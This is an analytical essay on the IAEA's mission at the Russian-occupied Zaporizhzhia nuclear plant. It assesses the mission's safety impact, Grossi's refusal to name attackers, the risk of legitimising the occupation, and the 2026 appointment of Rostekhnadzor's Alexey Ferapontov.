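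The plant was short of staff long before those attacks. It employed about 12,000 people before the war. In February 2024 its Russian-controlled management barred anyone still employed by Energoatom from the site and said that about 4,500 people were working for the new operator. A plant that generates no electricity needs fewer workers, so the shortage is smaller than the drop in staff. But the remaining staff have to maintain six ageing units, respond to blackouts and train new colleagues. The agency could report the shortage, but it had no power to bring back the people who had left.

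### How much credit the agency deserves

The absence of an accident is weak evidence that the mission has made the plant safer. The reactors have been off since 2022, which does more for safety than anything the IAEA has done there. The last one was shut down because the power supply was failing, not because the agency advised it. Wells supply the cooling water, and the plant's staff start the pumps, repair the equipment and decide which generators to run. Most of them would have done this work without the agency's few experts on site.

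A proper test would need a similar front-line plant without an agency team, and there isn't one. All of Ukraine's nuclear power plant sites have had a team since January 2023. Comparing the ZNPP before and after September 2022 does not help much either, because the fighting, the state of the reactors and the people in charge all changed within a few weeks.

The claim that the team's presence protects the plant from attack is especially hard to support. Shelling continued in the autumn of 2022, after the team had arrived. Since the end of that year, the site has had only two confirmed rounds of drone strikes, while drones have repeatedly hit the neighbouring town of Enerhodar. The attackers evidently treat the two differently, but fear of a radiation release would be enough to explain this, since neither army would gain from contaminating land it wants to hold. There is also some evidence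 against deterrence from Chornobyl, where a drone pierced the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor in February 2025 even though an agency team was stationed there.

The evidence is better for small technical improvements. On 22 December 2023 the team found boric acid on valves and floors in the safety system rooms of Unit 6, and a valve that was leaking continually. On later visits the deposits were much smaller. Boric acid corrodes steel, so cleaning it up was worthwhile. The plant's workers might have done so anyway, but presumably they did it because the team had seen the acid and would be back.

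The move to cold shutdown may be a larger example. When the plant lost external power on 2 December 2023, the four main coolant pumps at Unit 4 stopped while the unit was still hot. The agency had been urging the managers to find another source of steam so that every unit could cool down. The plant had diesel steam generators two weeks later, and the last hot unit went into cold shutdown the following year. SNRIU had also ordered the cold shutdown, though, and the plant had its own practical reasons for it. The agency probably helped by judging the new equipment sufficient, which left the managers without an excuse for keeping a reactor hot.

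The mission also supplies information that nobody else could provide credibly. After a fire near the cooling towers in 2025, the team checked for radiation with its own instruments and found no increase, according to the IAEA's *Update 309* (2025). A statement from either army would have convinced only its own side. Reliable readings can prevent a needless panic or evacuation, and in a real accident they would help neighbouring governments decide whom to protect, although they do not make the reactors themselves safer. A team of a few people also cannot replace a monitoring network that has lost most of its stations.

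The repair ceasefires are the strongest evidence that the mission has made the plant safer. Both governments agreed to them through the agency, its staff watched the work, and power came back soon afterwards. Most blackouts did not require a ceasefire. The 9th ended in a few hours without one, and the 22nd almost at once. But at least three, including the three longest, ended only after the agency had arranged a ceasefire.

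It is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. If the September 2026 ceasefire had failed and the diesel had run out about a week later, serious damage would still have been unlikely before late September. By the estimate given earlier, half the water around the fuel in a reactor would have boiled away roughly eight days after the last pump stopped. The spent fuel pools also had some margin, because staff had raised their water levels in August, as Rostampour noted. In that time Russia might have driven in more diesel, or the two governments might have found another mediator, as they have for prisoner exchanges.

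The agency ended a dangerous outage with time to spare, and has now done this at least three times, but it would be an overstatement to say that it prevented a meltdown. The work took a modest amount of staff time, 474 person-months (about 40 person-years) across all five Ukrainian sites by the end of August 2025, although the agency has complained of the strain on its resources.

However, the ceasefires have not made the power supply more robust. After the ninth, the plant again had only one power line, the one that had failed in August and November.

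## Whether the agency should say who attacks the plant

In November 2022 the Board blamed Russia for the danger at the ZNPP. According to the text published by the IAEA, it said Russia's attempts to take control of the plant had put "relentless levels of stress and pressure" on the staff, and it linked the power cuts to the fighting that followed the plant's seizure. Grossi, the Director General, condemns attacks on the plant but does not say who made them.

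The two positions conflict less than they seem. Russia openly controls the plant, so the Board did not need an investigation to say so. Grossi has been equally direct about facts of that kind, and reported in 2022 that Russian forces had detained the plant's director. It is much harder to say who launched a particular drone when each side blames the other. The Board has mostly avoided such questions too. The clearest exception is its July 2024 resolution, which blamed Russia for the missile that hit the children's hospital in Kyiv, although Moscow denied it. The governments that voted for that resolution could rely on their own intelligence and political judgement, but people would have taken the same statement from Grossi as an inspector's finding.

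### Three attacks

On 7 April 2024 drones hit the plant. The agency's experts went to the three places the drones had struck and saw drone remains, the scorched dome of Unit 6 and, at one location, blood beside a damaged military vehicle. They could therefore confirm the attack from what they had seen. The agency said the five principles had been violated but did not say who had violated them.

Moscow wanted the agency to name Ukraine as the attacker. Ukrainian military intelligence denied responsibility and accused Russia of staging attacks on the plant. The experts heard artillery firing from near the plant that month, but could not tell from this who was flying the drones.

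The agency had much less evidence when Alexander Yakovlev, the plant's chief engineer, was reported killed on 15 July 2026. That evening it said on X that Russia had told it he died in a drone strike near the site, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). Grossi condemned "the reported incident" as an unacceptable attack on the plant and its management. Rosatom said the drone had hit Yakovlev's vehicle where the industrial site meets the town and also killed the driver.

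There is no sign that the agency's experts saw the strike or examined the vehicle. The plant had reported several other drone attacks in Enerhodar that week. The experts reported seeing only one trace of those attacks, smoke in the direction of the hospital.

Russian investigators called Yakovlev's killing a deliberate terrorist act. Likhachev, Rosatom's head, complained that the agency had responded without naming those responsible, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Refuses to Assign Blame for Zaporozhye Nuke Plant Engineer's Murder* (2026). Kyiv does not appear to have asked the agency to name anyone. Ukraine had come close to claiming a similar killing in October 2024, when a car bomb in Enerhodar killed Andriy Korotkyi, who worked in security at the plant. Ukrainian military intelligence published a video of the explosion and called him a war criminal. That earlier case makes Russia's account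 of Yakovlev's death plausible but does not prove it.

By November 2026 attacks on staff had become frequent. On the morning of 9 November a drone killed an electrician on his way to his shift. *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) reports that the agency said drones had killed him and a worker at the neighbouring thermal power station. The agency had recorded three deaths among the nuclear plant's staff since 29 October, one of them alleged only by Russian officials. Likhachev counted four in two weeks and 14 since April, according to Vesti, a Russian state outlet. The counts may cover slightly different periods. As in July, nobody has reported that the agency's experts witnessed the strikes.

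Grossi called the attacks unacceptable and contrary to the basic principles of nuclear safety, the Ukrainian news site ForUA reported. He said all such attacks on nuclear plant workers had to stop at once. In a speech to the Board on 19 November, Ulyanov urged the agency's leadership to take a tougher position and name the culprit directly, according to RIA Novosti. Kyiv again seems to have made no similar demand.

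Grossi's language grew stronger during 2026, although he still did not name an attacker. That spring, after the plant reported that a drone attack had killed someone at its transport workshop, he called the incident a "stark reminder" of the dangers and urged "all parties" to show restraint, according to the IAEA. In July he condemned the reported attack on Yakovlev, and in November he demanded an end to attacks on staff. Ulyanov said the agency's wording had begun to change "in the right direction", partly under Russian influence, RT reported. He may be right, but the attacks had also become deadlier, which could by itself explain the stronger language.

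### Why Grossi will not name an attacker

World Nuclear News quoted Grossi as telling a UN press conference in 2024 that the agency's staff are inspectors, "not political speculators or analysts". He said they would need "indisputable evidence" that a weapon had come "from a certain place" before blaming anyone. According to Kommersant, he said again on 18 November 2026 that the agency had to be able to check its statements independently.

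Vesti reported that in October 2026 he also said an international organisation had to remain impartial. He said Western countries sometimes asked him to name attackers too, and accepted that his position might displease both sides.

He sets a very high standard of proof. Fragments can show what kind of drone hit a building, but both armies fly small drones built from similar commercial parts. An investigator would need further evidence to show where a drone came from, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals or data from the drone itself. The agency's experts at the plant know reactors, not weapons, and they often arrive after somebody else has controlled the scene for hours or days, as they did in Enerhodar in July 2025.

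Grossi does not apply the same standard to reporting an attack. According to the Russian news site Vek, he said in November that the agency's job was to inform the world promptly about attacks, including those it could not verify. This explains the statement on Yakovlev, in which the agency passed on Russia's account, identified it as Russia's, and condemned the attack without confirming it.

However, limited evidence only partly explains his silence. In February 2025 a drone hit the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chornobyl, which Ukraine controls. The agency's team heard the explosion at 1.50 a.m. and saw smoke and fire from its dormitory, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025), and Ukraine told the team that a drone was the cause. By the next day the experts had unrestricted access to the site and had inspected the damage at length, according to the IAEA's *Update 276*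 (2025). Ukraine said the drone was Russian and Moscow denied it. Grossi kept to his policy of not naming the attacker, although the agency had far better access than it usually gets at Enerhodar.

Grossi's caution is harder to justify after the January 2026 strikes on Ukrainian substations, which Ulyanov defended as retaliation. Grossi could have cited that defence without analysing any fragments. His continued caution suggests he wants to avoid blaming either side even when the evidence is good.

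He partly acknowledged this at the November press conference, when he said there were "political" as well as technical considerations and that he would begin with the technical ones. Vesti and Vek quoted only the technical ones.

A respectable argument for a blanket rule against naming attackers is that if Grossi named them whenever he had proof, people would read meaning into his silences. Suppose he blamed Russia for a strike on a substation, where Ukraine had given his staff full access, but said nothing about a drone at Enerhodar because the evidence was poor. Moscow would say he was protecting Ukraine. The reverse could happen too, because Russia controls what the experts see at the ZNPP and has good reason to show them damage it attributes to Ukraine. Case-by-case attribution could therefore produce a misleading tally of attacks even if every finding were correct.

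### The complaint that silence protects the attacker

Russian officials say that Grossi's neutral statements let Ukraine attack the plant without political consequences. According to Vek, Likhachev complained that the agency responded neutrally even when high-precision Western weapons killed plant workers. Ukraine and its supporters can make the same complaint about appeals to "both sides", which treat a country defending its own power station the same as the country that seized it. After a drone hit an agency vehicle during a staff rotation in December 2024, Zelensky blamed Russia and called for a decisive response. The agency said in *Update 265* (2024) that it would stay at the plant despite the attack.

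The complaint is strongest when applied to the five principles. Publicity is the only penalty for breaking them. The agency named no violator in April 2024, so neither government had to answer for the attack. Either army could break the principles and still tell its allies that the other had done it.

Naming an attacker would not necessarily stop the attacks, though. The Board has named Russia repeatedly, and Russia has kept the plant and continued to strike the grid. Ukraine depends more on foreign support, so a credible finding against it could have more effect. This may partly explain why Moscow presses so hard for attribution and Kyiv has been quieter about the attacks on staff. Most of the drones that hit a Russian-held town on the front line are probably Ukrainian, but Grossi would need much better evidence than that to blame Ukraine for a particular death.

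Governments can authorise a technical agency to say who carried out an attack. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Syria refused to admit the investigators, but they used samples, interviews and satellite images to attribute several attacks to its air force. Russia opposed the decision, arguing that only the Security Council could assign such a power. Russia now wants the head of the IAEA to name attackers without a new mandate from member states.

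The Board could ask the Secretariat to set up a similar team, but it has not. The team would need weapons specialists. It would also have to examine Russian strikes on substations as well as drones at Enerhodar, so Russia might stop supporting attribution.

### The "dirty bomb" inspections

The agency has settled one disputed accusation in this war. In October 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine asked the agency to inspect the places concerned, and inspectors visited a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a uranium-processing plant at Zhovti Vody and a machine-building works in Dnipro.

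They went there under Ukraine's safeguards agreement and its Additional Protocol, a supplementary treaty that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material and activities beyond the sites they routinely visit. Such a visit is called complementary access. Ukraine's invitation made the inspections quicker and easier, but the agency had the legal power to carry them out without it.

The inspectors also had a question they could answer, which was whether there were signs of undeclared nuclear activities or materials at three locations. They did not have to determine what Ukraine's leaders intended. They could compare what they saw with Ukraine's declarations and take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with cloth. A laboratory can detect uranium or plutonium particles on the cloth even when they are far too small to see.

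The inspectors found no such signs. In November the Board welcomed this finding and said it showed the allegations "to be unfounded", according to the IAEA. The Board's conclusion went slightly further than the inspectors' evidence. Somebody can make a dirty bomb from a radioactive source used in a hospital or factory, which safeguards may not cover, and inspecting three sites cannot rule out work elsewhere. But Russia had made a specific accusation, and the inspectors had found nothing to support it. As in the disputes over the plant, the Secretariat reported the facts and the Board decided what to conclude from them about Russia.

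The table compares those inspections with three of the attacks.

| Dispute | Basis for access | Question | What the experts could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dirty bomb" allegation, 2022 | Safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | Were there undeclared nuclear activities or materials at three sites? | The sites and environmental samples | They found no indications |
| Strikes on the ZNPP, April 2024 | Consent of those who control the plant | Who launched the drones? | Drone remains and damage | They confirmed the hits, but the agency named no attacker |
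| Strike on Chornobyl, February 2025 | Ukraine's consent | Who launched the drone? | The damaged shelter | They assessed the damage, but the agency named no attacker |
| Reported killing of Yakovlev, July 2026 | Consent of those who control the area | Who launched the drone? | Nothing, as far as is known | The agency relayed Russia's account and named no attacker |

At Chornobyl the experts had good access but faced a question outside their expertise. At the ZNPP, an inspector could check Ukraine's claim that Russia keeps munitions in the turbine buildings just by looking. But the plant's managers have kept the experts out of parts of those buildings, and the agency has no legal right to insist on entry.

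### Whether naming an attacker would cost access

Grossi has never blamed either government for an attack on the plant, and many people assume that he stays silent to protect the mission. That may have been among the political considerations he mentioned in November, but he did not give it as a reason in any of the statements quoted above. His silence also means that nobody can test the assumption directly.

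Russia has let the experts stay despite the Board's demands, Grossi's critical reports and his refusal to name Ukraine. In July 2026 Ulyanov called for a harsher response to Ukrainian actions but still described the agency's role at the plant as important, according to RIA Novosti. Russia would also lose the experts' help with power line repairs if it expelled them. None of this shows how Moscow would react if Grossi himself accused it of firing on a nuclear site.

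Naming Ukraine would also be risky, because Grossi needs Kyiv's cooperation too. In November 2026 Ulyanov said there was no sign that Ukraine would guarantee Grossi's safety on a visit to the plant, Kommersant reported. That is a Russian claim, and it concerns a visit by Grossi, not the mission. But Ukraine, like Russia, would harm its own interests by obstructing the agency.

Iran's conduct shows that silence can also harm the agency's work. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and its officials accused Grossi of failing to condemn the attacks. Iranian officials were also angry about his earlier report on Iran's nuclear activities and had security reasons for keeping inspectors away, so his silence was at most one of several causes.

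Ulyanov has offered a different explanation of Grossi's motives. In September 2026 he said that Grossi did not want to spoil his relations with Ukraine and the West, according to RIA Novosti. This is conjecture, and it would not explain why Grossi also declines to blame Russia.

Grossi's campaign to become UN Secretary-General gives him another possible reason for caution, because Russia, the United States, Britain, France and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council. But he was already refusing to name attackers in 2024, before he entered the race. The campaign could have made him less willing to change the policy, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

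Naming an attacker is more likely to slow cooperation than to get the agency's experts expelled. If Grossi had accused a government just before the repair ceasefire of September 2026, and that government had taken a week longer to agree to it, the plant could have run short of diesel even with his experts still there. This is also conjecture, and Grossi would find it hard to prove that such a delay was a reprisal.

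Grossi could make more evidence public without saying who was responsible. After an attack, the agency could routinely publish photographs of the damage and drone fragments, the time and direction of any fire its staff heard, and a list of the places they asked to see but could not. Governments and independent investigators could compare this with radar data and satellite images. Russia might respond by showing the agency's staff less, so Grossi would have to apply the same rule at every Ukrainian site and to both sides' attacks.

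## Whether working with Russia legitimises the occupation

Kyiv complains that Grossi is too comfortable with Russia, though Moscow also criticises him, for not blaming Ukraine for attacks. Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries object to his dealings with the Russian bodies that run the occupied plant, and so do Greenpeace and Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental organisation Bellona. They argue that ordinary contacts, such as conferences, training courses and senior appointments, make Russia's seizure of the plant look normal. Nikitin calls the agency's attitude since 2022 "practical non-intervention", as Digges reported in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (2026).

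An occupation can gain legitimacy in law, if others recognise the occupier's title to the territory, or in practice, if they get used to dealing with the occupier. The agency has refused any legal recognition. But UN General Assembly resolution ES-11/4, which Grossi says the agency follows, also asks international organisations to avoid dealings that others might interpret as recognition. By that standard, the agency must also consider how its dealings with Russia look, although Moscow can interpret almost any meeting in its own favour.

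The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1971, when South Africa was illegally occupying Namibia. The judges advised other states to avoid dealings that implied South African rule was lawful, but added that non-recognition should not deprive Namibia's people of the benefits of international cooperation. By analogy, the agency can help to keep the ZNPP's reactors cool, because an accident would harm the people living nearby. The analogy gives much weaker support to a training partnership with Rosatom or a senior post for a Russian regulator.

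### The plant's status

The agency has been firmest on safeguards. It still checks the fuel at the ZNPP under Ukraine's safeguards agreement. In November 2022, according to the IAEA, the Board asked Russian personnel to leave the plant partly so that inspectors could do this "fully and safely". These inspections are inconsistent with Russia's claim to own the plant, but Russia allows them.

Practice has moved furthest from the agency's legal position in licensing. The Board recognises the licence that SNRIU issued to Energoatom, but Digges reported that Rostekhnadzor has now issued its own operating licences for three of the six reactors. The Russian licences do not change the plant's status at the IAEA. They matter at the plant itself, where a manager would risk his job by ignoring an order from Rostekhnadzor but not one from SNRIU. They may also make it harder to return the plant to Ukraine,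 because SNRIU would have to review years of maintenance and staff training that it had not supervised.

Ukraine's Foreign Ministry has condemned Russia's "centralized control" of the plant and urged the IAEA to use every available means to put more pressure on Moscow, according to Ukrinform's *MFA Ukraine responds to Russian attempts to legitimize control over Zaporizhzhia NPP*. The agency can do little more than report what it sees and refuse to treat Rostekhnadzor as the lawful regulator, and it already does both.

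The IAEA's meetings with Russian officials are more open to criticism. Rosatom calls them "interdepartmental consultations" between Russia and the agency, and used the term again for the July 2026 talks in Kaliningrad, according to Sputnik's *Ukrainian Attacks on Zaporozhye Nuclear Power Plant Sharply Escalate* (2026). The term makes the talks sound like routine business about a plant on Russian territory. The head of Rostekhnadzor attended the June 2025 round, which made it easier for Moscow to present the talks as acceptance of its authority.

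Grossi cannot avoid these meetings, but he could limit the damage by saying in each announcement that he is meeting the people who control the plant and that this does not make them its lawful operator or regulator. Russia has tolerated the same point in his reports to the Board.

### The dispute over restarting the reactors

In June 2025, 48 delegations told the Board in a joint statement that no reactor could restart until the plant was back under the control of the Ukrainian regulator, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine. Energy Map's *Restart of the Zapadnaya NPP is possible only under the control of* (2025), which counted 49 signatories, quotes them as also arguing that Russia's continued control, with its troops and military equipment, itself violated the seven pillars. Grossi has reported the troops and the equipment but has not drawn that conclusion.

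According to Energoatom, German Galushchenko, then Ukraine's energy minister, warned that a Russian attempt to restart the units could have "unpredictable consequences". His warning has a good engineering basis, because a restarted reactor would lose the safety margin it gained from years of being shut down.

Grossi has said that the plant would need dependable cooling water and off-site power before it could restart. For now, his conditions and the delegations' both rule out a restart. If Russia built a new water supply and connected the plant securely to the Russian grid, it would meet his conditions but not theirs. The agency's experts would then have to watch a reactor start up under a Russian licence, and Moscow would publicise anything favourable they said as approval.

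The agency could object to a restart without leaving its technical remit. Grossi could report that the pumps worked and still say that the plant did not meet the agency's standards, because two rival regulators claim authority over it. Refusing to assess a restart at all would let the agency avoid appearing to legitimise the occupation, but neighbouring countries would then have to rely on Rosatom's account of a reactor running on a front line.

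### Reaching the plant through occupied territory

In early 2025, after a planned rotation across the front line did not go ahead, the agency changed its team at the ZNPP through Russian-held territory. In August 2022 Putin had dropped his demand for a route through Russia, so this looked like a gain for Moscow. Ukraine formally protested to the agency's leadership, condemning the trip as a violation of its sovereignty and warning against repeating it, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA rotates staff at Zaporizhzhia NPP via Russian-occupied territory*.

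The Foreign Ministry also described the journey as "a humanitarian evacuation under life-threatening conditions", not a staff rotation. This let Ukraine object to the route without insisting that tired experts stay at the plant until the fighting eased. It also made the journey an exception, since regular rotations through occupied land would suggest that Russia has the right to decide who enters that part of Ukraine. The description fits the departing experts better than their replacements, who were travelling towards the danger.

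Ukraine called Russia's conduct blackmail and accused it of disrupting the earlier rotations. If Russia blocked the usual route to force the agency to use the Russian one, the agency rewarded the tactic by going. But the change of route alone does not prove that Russia planned it, because fighting can also close a crossing. The agency did not recognise Russian sovereignty by passing through Russian checkpoints, any more than aid workers do elsewhere. Ukraine still had good reason to protest promptly, since a route that nobody objects to can become the normal one.

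### American proposals to run or share the plant

American proposals would change the plant's status far more than anything Grossi has done. In a telephone call on 19 March 2025, Trump suggested to Zelensky that the United States could own Ukraine's nuclear plants, and argued that American ownership would protect them. Zelensky replied that the ZNPP belonged to Ukraine, though he was willing to discuss American investment there. In later proposals for a peace settlement, American negotiators suggested sharing either the plant or its electricity.

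| Date | Proposal | Who would run the plant | What Russia would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Trump's suggestion of American ownership | The United States | Not specified |
| April 2025 | American peace terms that treated the plant as Ukrainian | The United States | Some of the electricity |
| November 2025 | A 28-point American peace plan | Not specified, but the IAEA would supervise the restart | Half of the electricity |
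| December 2025 | A joint company, as Zelensky described the American position | The United States, Ukraine and Russia, with an American chief manager | A third of the company |
| December 2025 | Ukraine's counter-proposal | The United States and Ukraine | Possibly some of the American half of the electricity |

In March 2024 the Board called for the plant's return under its Ukrainian licence. An American company could in principle meet that condition by working for Energoatom under SNRIU's supervision. A company that was one-third Russian could hardly do so, because Russia would have gained by force a share in a plant it had no claim to before. Even the April version would have given Russia electricity in return for leaving.

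The November plan would have changed the agency's role the most. The agency does not license or operate power plants. If it supervised a restart and a diesel generator failed, the agency, the operator or a national regulator would have to decide whether to shut the reactor down, and the plan did not specify which. The agency might also have ended up certifying the safety of an arrangement that the Board had never approved.

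The agency would not legitimise Russia's seizure of the plant by helping to carry out a settlement that Ukraine had accepted, since a country may choose to share its own power station. Critics could answer that Ukraine had agreed only under military pressure, and that other governments might conclude they could gain a share in a reactor by seizing it.

Russia's position has been less consistent than its official statements suggest. In March 2025 its Foreign Ministry ruled out joint operation with any country, citing safety and liability. That December, according to Kommersant, Putin told Russian business leaders that Moscow and Washington were discussing joint management of the plant without Ukraine. The ministry's objections would apply equally to an American partner.

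No shared arrangement was in place by early December 2026.

### Chudakov and the agency's work with Rosatom

Greenpeace raised the question of Russian influence inside the Secretariat in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia seized the ZNPP, when it asked Grossi to suspend Mikhail Chudakov. Chudakov, a Russian who had held senior posts at Rosatom, had been a deputy director general and head of the agency's Department of Nuclear Energy since 2015. Greenpeace also wanted the agency to disclose any contacts between him and Rosatom since the invasion, according to Digges (2026), in *IAEA suspends senior Russian official*.

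Greenpeace feared that Ukraine would no longer trust the agency to keep sensitive information confidential. The concern was reasonable even without a leak, because a government that doubts who will read its reports may put less in them. But no public evidence has emerged that Chudakov passed confidential information to Rosatom, and Ukraine later invited agency teams to all its nuclear power plants.

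Chudakov stayed in his post for another four years. The agency put him on administrative leave in September 2026 over a 76-page book, *Treatise on Life*, which he had published the year before under the name Valentin Voyutin. In it, he disparaged feminists and LGBT people and supported authoritarian government. He had promoted the book to young nuclear professionals in Vienna, and some of them took it to the agency's ethics office. The ethics investigation concerned the book, so the suspension does not prove that Greenpeace was right about Rosatom.

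The agency's cooperation with Rosatom is much better documented. Rosatom's Technical Academy is one of the agency's Collaborating Centres, partner institutions for its training and research, and in October 2024 the agency extended that status and widened its scope. Joint programmes have continued to bring specialists from other countries to Russian nuclear facilities. In September 2025 Chudakov led an agency delegation to Rosatom's floating nuclear power plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, in the Russian Far East. Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom subsidiary where he used to work, hosted the visit. Rosatom was promoting small reactors to foreign customers at the time.

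None of this is necessarily improper. Other large nuclear countries also host the agency's courses, and the agency has to deal with the nuclear industries of its members. Dmitry Gorchakov, another nuclear expert at Bellona, told Digges that it would be "extremely difficult to prove" that Chudakov was serving Rosatom instead of the agency. The same visit can serve both the agency, which promotes nuclear power around the world, and Rosatom, which sells it worldwide.

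Gorchakov also pointed out that the Board and the General Conference have never told the Secretariat to stop cooperating with Russia or Rosatom. The November 2022 resolution contains no such instruction. Only the last of its eight operative paragraphs told Grossi to do anything, which was to keep monitoring the situation and reporting on it. Two months earlier, the Board had objected to Rosatom's presence at the ZNPP, so its members knew about the corporation's role and still did not restrict the agency's other dealings with it.

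This is a good answer to the charge that Grossi disobeyed the Board, but it does not show that he used his discretion well. Nobody required the agency to expand the academy's status in the year the Board called for unauthorised personnel, including Rosatom's, to leave the plant. A repair crew at the ZNPP cannot work without Russia's cooperation, but the agency could hold a training course in another country. It therefore has a much weaker excuse for working with the academy than for the talks in Kaliningrad.

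Nikitin blames the rules as well as the people. He told Digges that the war had divided nuclear countries into aggressors, victims and relatively neutral states, but that the industry still worked "without a referee" under rules from before the invasion. If he is right, removing one Russian official would change little. Member states would have to decide which kinds of cooperation a country loses when it occupies another's nuclear plant, which they have not done.

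Grossi's trip to Moscow in September 2025 included both necessary and avoidable contact with Russia. He attended World Atomic Week, a forum marking the 80th anniversary of Russia's nuclear industry, and met Rosatom's representatives. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry said Russian propaganda was exploiting the agency's participation (Taradiuk, 2025, *Ukraine condemns IAEA chief's visit to Russia, Rosatom meeting*).

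The ZNPP's longest blackout had begun a few days before the visit, so Grossi had an urgent reason to speak to the Russian leadership. He could have held those talks without attending an anniversary celebration. Attending as a guest may have made his hosts more willing to help, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

### The choice of Alexey Ferapontov

On 16 November 2026 Grossi sent the Board's 35 members a note proposing Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, to replace the suspended Chudakov as head of the Department of Nuclear Energy. The Associated Press saw the note, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). Grossi also proposed an American as deputy director general for management and a candidate from North Macedonia as a director in the Department of Safeguards. He offered the Board an informal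 briefing but did not need its approval for the appointments.

Ferapontov has worked in Russia's nuclear regulatory system since 2003 and has been deputy head of Rostekhnadzor since 2008. He made what Greenpeace called a "working" visit to the occupied plant in April 2024. Ukraine had imposed sanctions on him on 12 February 2023 for his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the plant's seizure and bring it under Russian regulation.

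On 17 November Ukraine's Foreign Ministry urged Grossi to drop the appointment and asked member states to block it. The ministry said its objection was "not about the candidate's citizenship" but about his involvement in those efforts, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine protests IAEA Chief Grossi’s plan to appoint Russian official as deputy* (2026). Greenpeace wrote to Grossi the same day. The foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, then called the plan "categorically unacceptable" and said the appointment would endorse impunity and damage the agency's credibility.

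Grossi defended his choice at a press conference on 18 November, the first day of the Board's regular meeting. "When I appoint somebody, I'm not appointing a country," he said. He described Ferapontov as a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security, and said he made such appointments on the basis of technical experience and ability.

The day before Grossi answered, Ukraine had said that Ferapontov's nationality was not the issue. Grossi's answer would have been a good reply to a demand that no Russian hold the post, but it did not address whether someone who had helped run the regulator claiming authority over the ZNPP should hold high office in an agency that rejects that claim.

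Roman Ustinov, Russia's deputy representative in Vienna, announced on 21 November that Grossi had appointed Ferapontov. According to Sputnik's *Grossi Denies Political Motive Behind Appointing Russian Official as IAEA Deputy Head* (2026), Ustinov said Ukraine had tried to challenge the appointment at the Board meeting. Vesti reported that he also said every head of the department since the agency was founded had been a Soviet or Russian national. Ferapontov is due to start work in Vienna in early 2027.

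In a joint statement on 24 November, Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse the decision at once. They called it a "fundamental contradiction of the Agency's mandate" (Powers 2026, *Ukraine condemns decision to hand world nuclear body lead role*). According to UNN, they also accused Grossi of institutional weakness and said the moment called for principle, not spinelessness. Sybiha ordered a formal diplomatic protest the same day, BlackSeaNews reported.

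The ministries based their legal argument on Article VII of the Statute, which makes competence and integrity the main criteria for choosing staff and protects the staff's independence. They did not dispute Ferapontov's technical knowledge, so their argument depends on his integrity. Article VII also requires the Director General to give due regard to members' financial contributions and to recruit from a wide range of countries, but only after he has satisfied the main criteria. Grossi could therefore properly consider Russia's size and contributions, which Nikitin cited as part of the political background, but not to excuse a candidate who lacked integrity.

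Whether Ferapontov fails this test depends on facts that are only partly public. He is a senior official of the body that licensed three of the reactors, and he visited the plant under occupation. Ukraine's sanctions on him reflect its government's judgement, not a court's, and it is not publicly known whether he signed the licences or shaped the policy behind them. Still, he was second in rank at the regulator throughout, which connects him to the plant much more directly than Chudakov was connected to it by his earlier career at Rosatom.

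The European Union also regretted the appointment. Its foreign affairs spokesman, Christian Wigand, linked Russia's participation in international forums to Moscow's efforts to normalise its standing. His point applies to Russia's seat on the Board as much as to a post in the Secretariat, but Russia holds the seat under the Statute's rules on designation, whereas Grossi chose Ferapontov himself.

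In a BBC interview reported on 28 November, Grossi called the appointment an ordinary staffing matter and said he was not rewarding a country. According to Vesti, he also said that international civil servants were fully independent of their governments and that nobody had protested when Chudakov, another Russian, held the post.

The comparison with Chudakov is poor. He took office in 2015, seven years before Russia seized the plant, so nobody could have cited the seizure when Grossi's predecessor appointed him. Greenpeace did object publicly within two weeks of the seizure. The rule on independence is more relevant, but it governs what Ferapontov may do after he arrives, whereas Ukraine's complaint is mostly about what he and Rostekhnadzor have already done.

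Some of the alarm about Ferapontov's future authority is also excessive. Six deputy directors general share the rank that Powers described as the agency's second-highest, and each runs one department. Ferapontov's department helps countries plan nuclear power programmes and works on reactor technology, fuel and training. The mission at the ZNPP draws its experts from nuclear safety and security and from safeguards, which other departments handle. A written rule excluding him from all work on Ukraine would meet part of Kyiv's concern, but the appointment would still have symbolic value for Moscow.

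The critics have the better case on this appointment. Custom did not require Grossi to choose this particular Russian, and he could have looked for one with no role at the occupied plant. He might have had few candidates, because Rosatom and Rostekhnadzor employ most of Russia's senior nuclear officials, but one could have come from a university or research institute. No one has shown that the appointment helped to repair a power line or get an inspector into a locked room.

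### Grossi's campaign to lead the United Nations

Grossi is also a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and Russia can veto him. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry said this made it especially important for the agency to choose its staff without political influence. Nikitin told Digges that some experts suspected "a kind of deal" behind the choice of Ferapontov.

No evidence of a deal is public. The suspicion rests mainly on timing, since Grossi sent his note to the Board four days before the Security Council's ninth straw poll on the candidates. But Grossi could hardly have planned the vacancy, which arose because of Chudakov's book, and according to Ustinov, Moscow had always supplied the head of that department. The same note included an American nominee for another senior post. That could also be seen as a favour to a veto power, but the agency's members have long expected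 a share of its senior jobs.

A bargain with Russia would also have been a risky way for Grossi to win, because seeking Russia's support this way would have annoyed at least one other permanent member of the Security Council. Britain and France can also veto a candidate, and France belongs to the European Union, which criticised the appointment.

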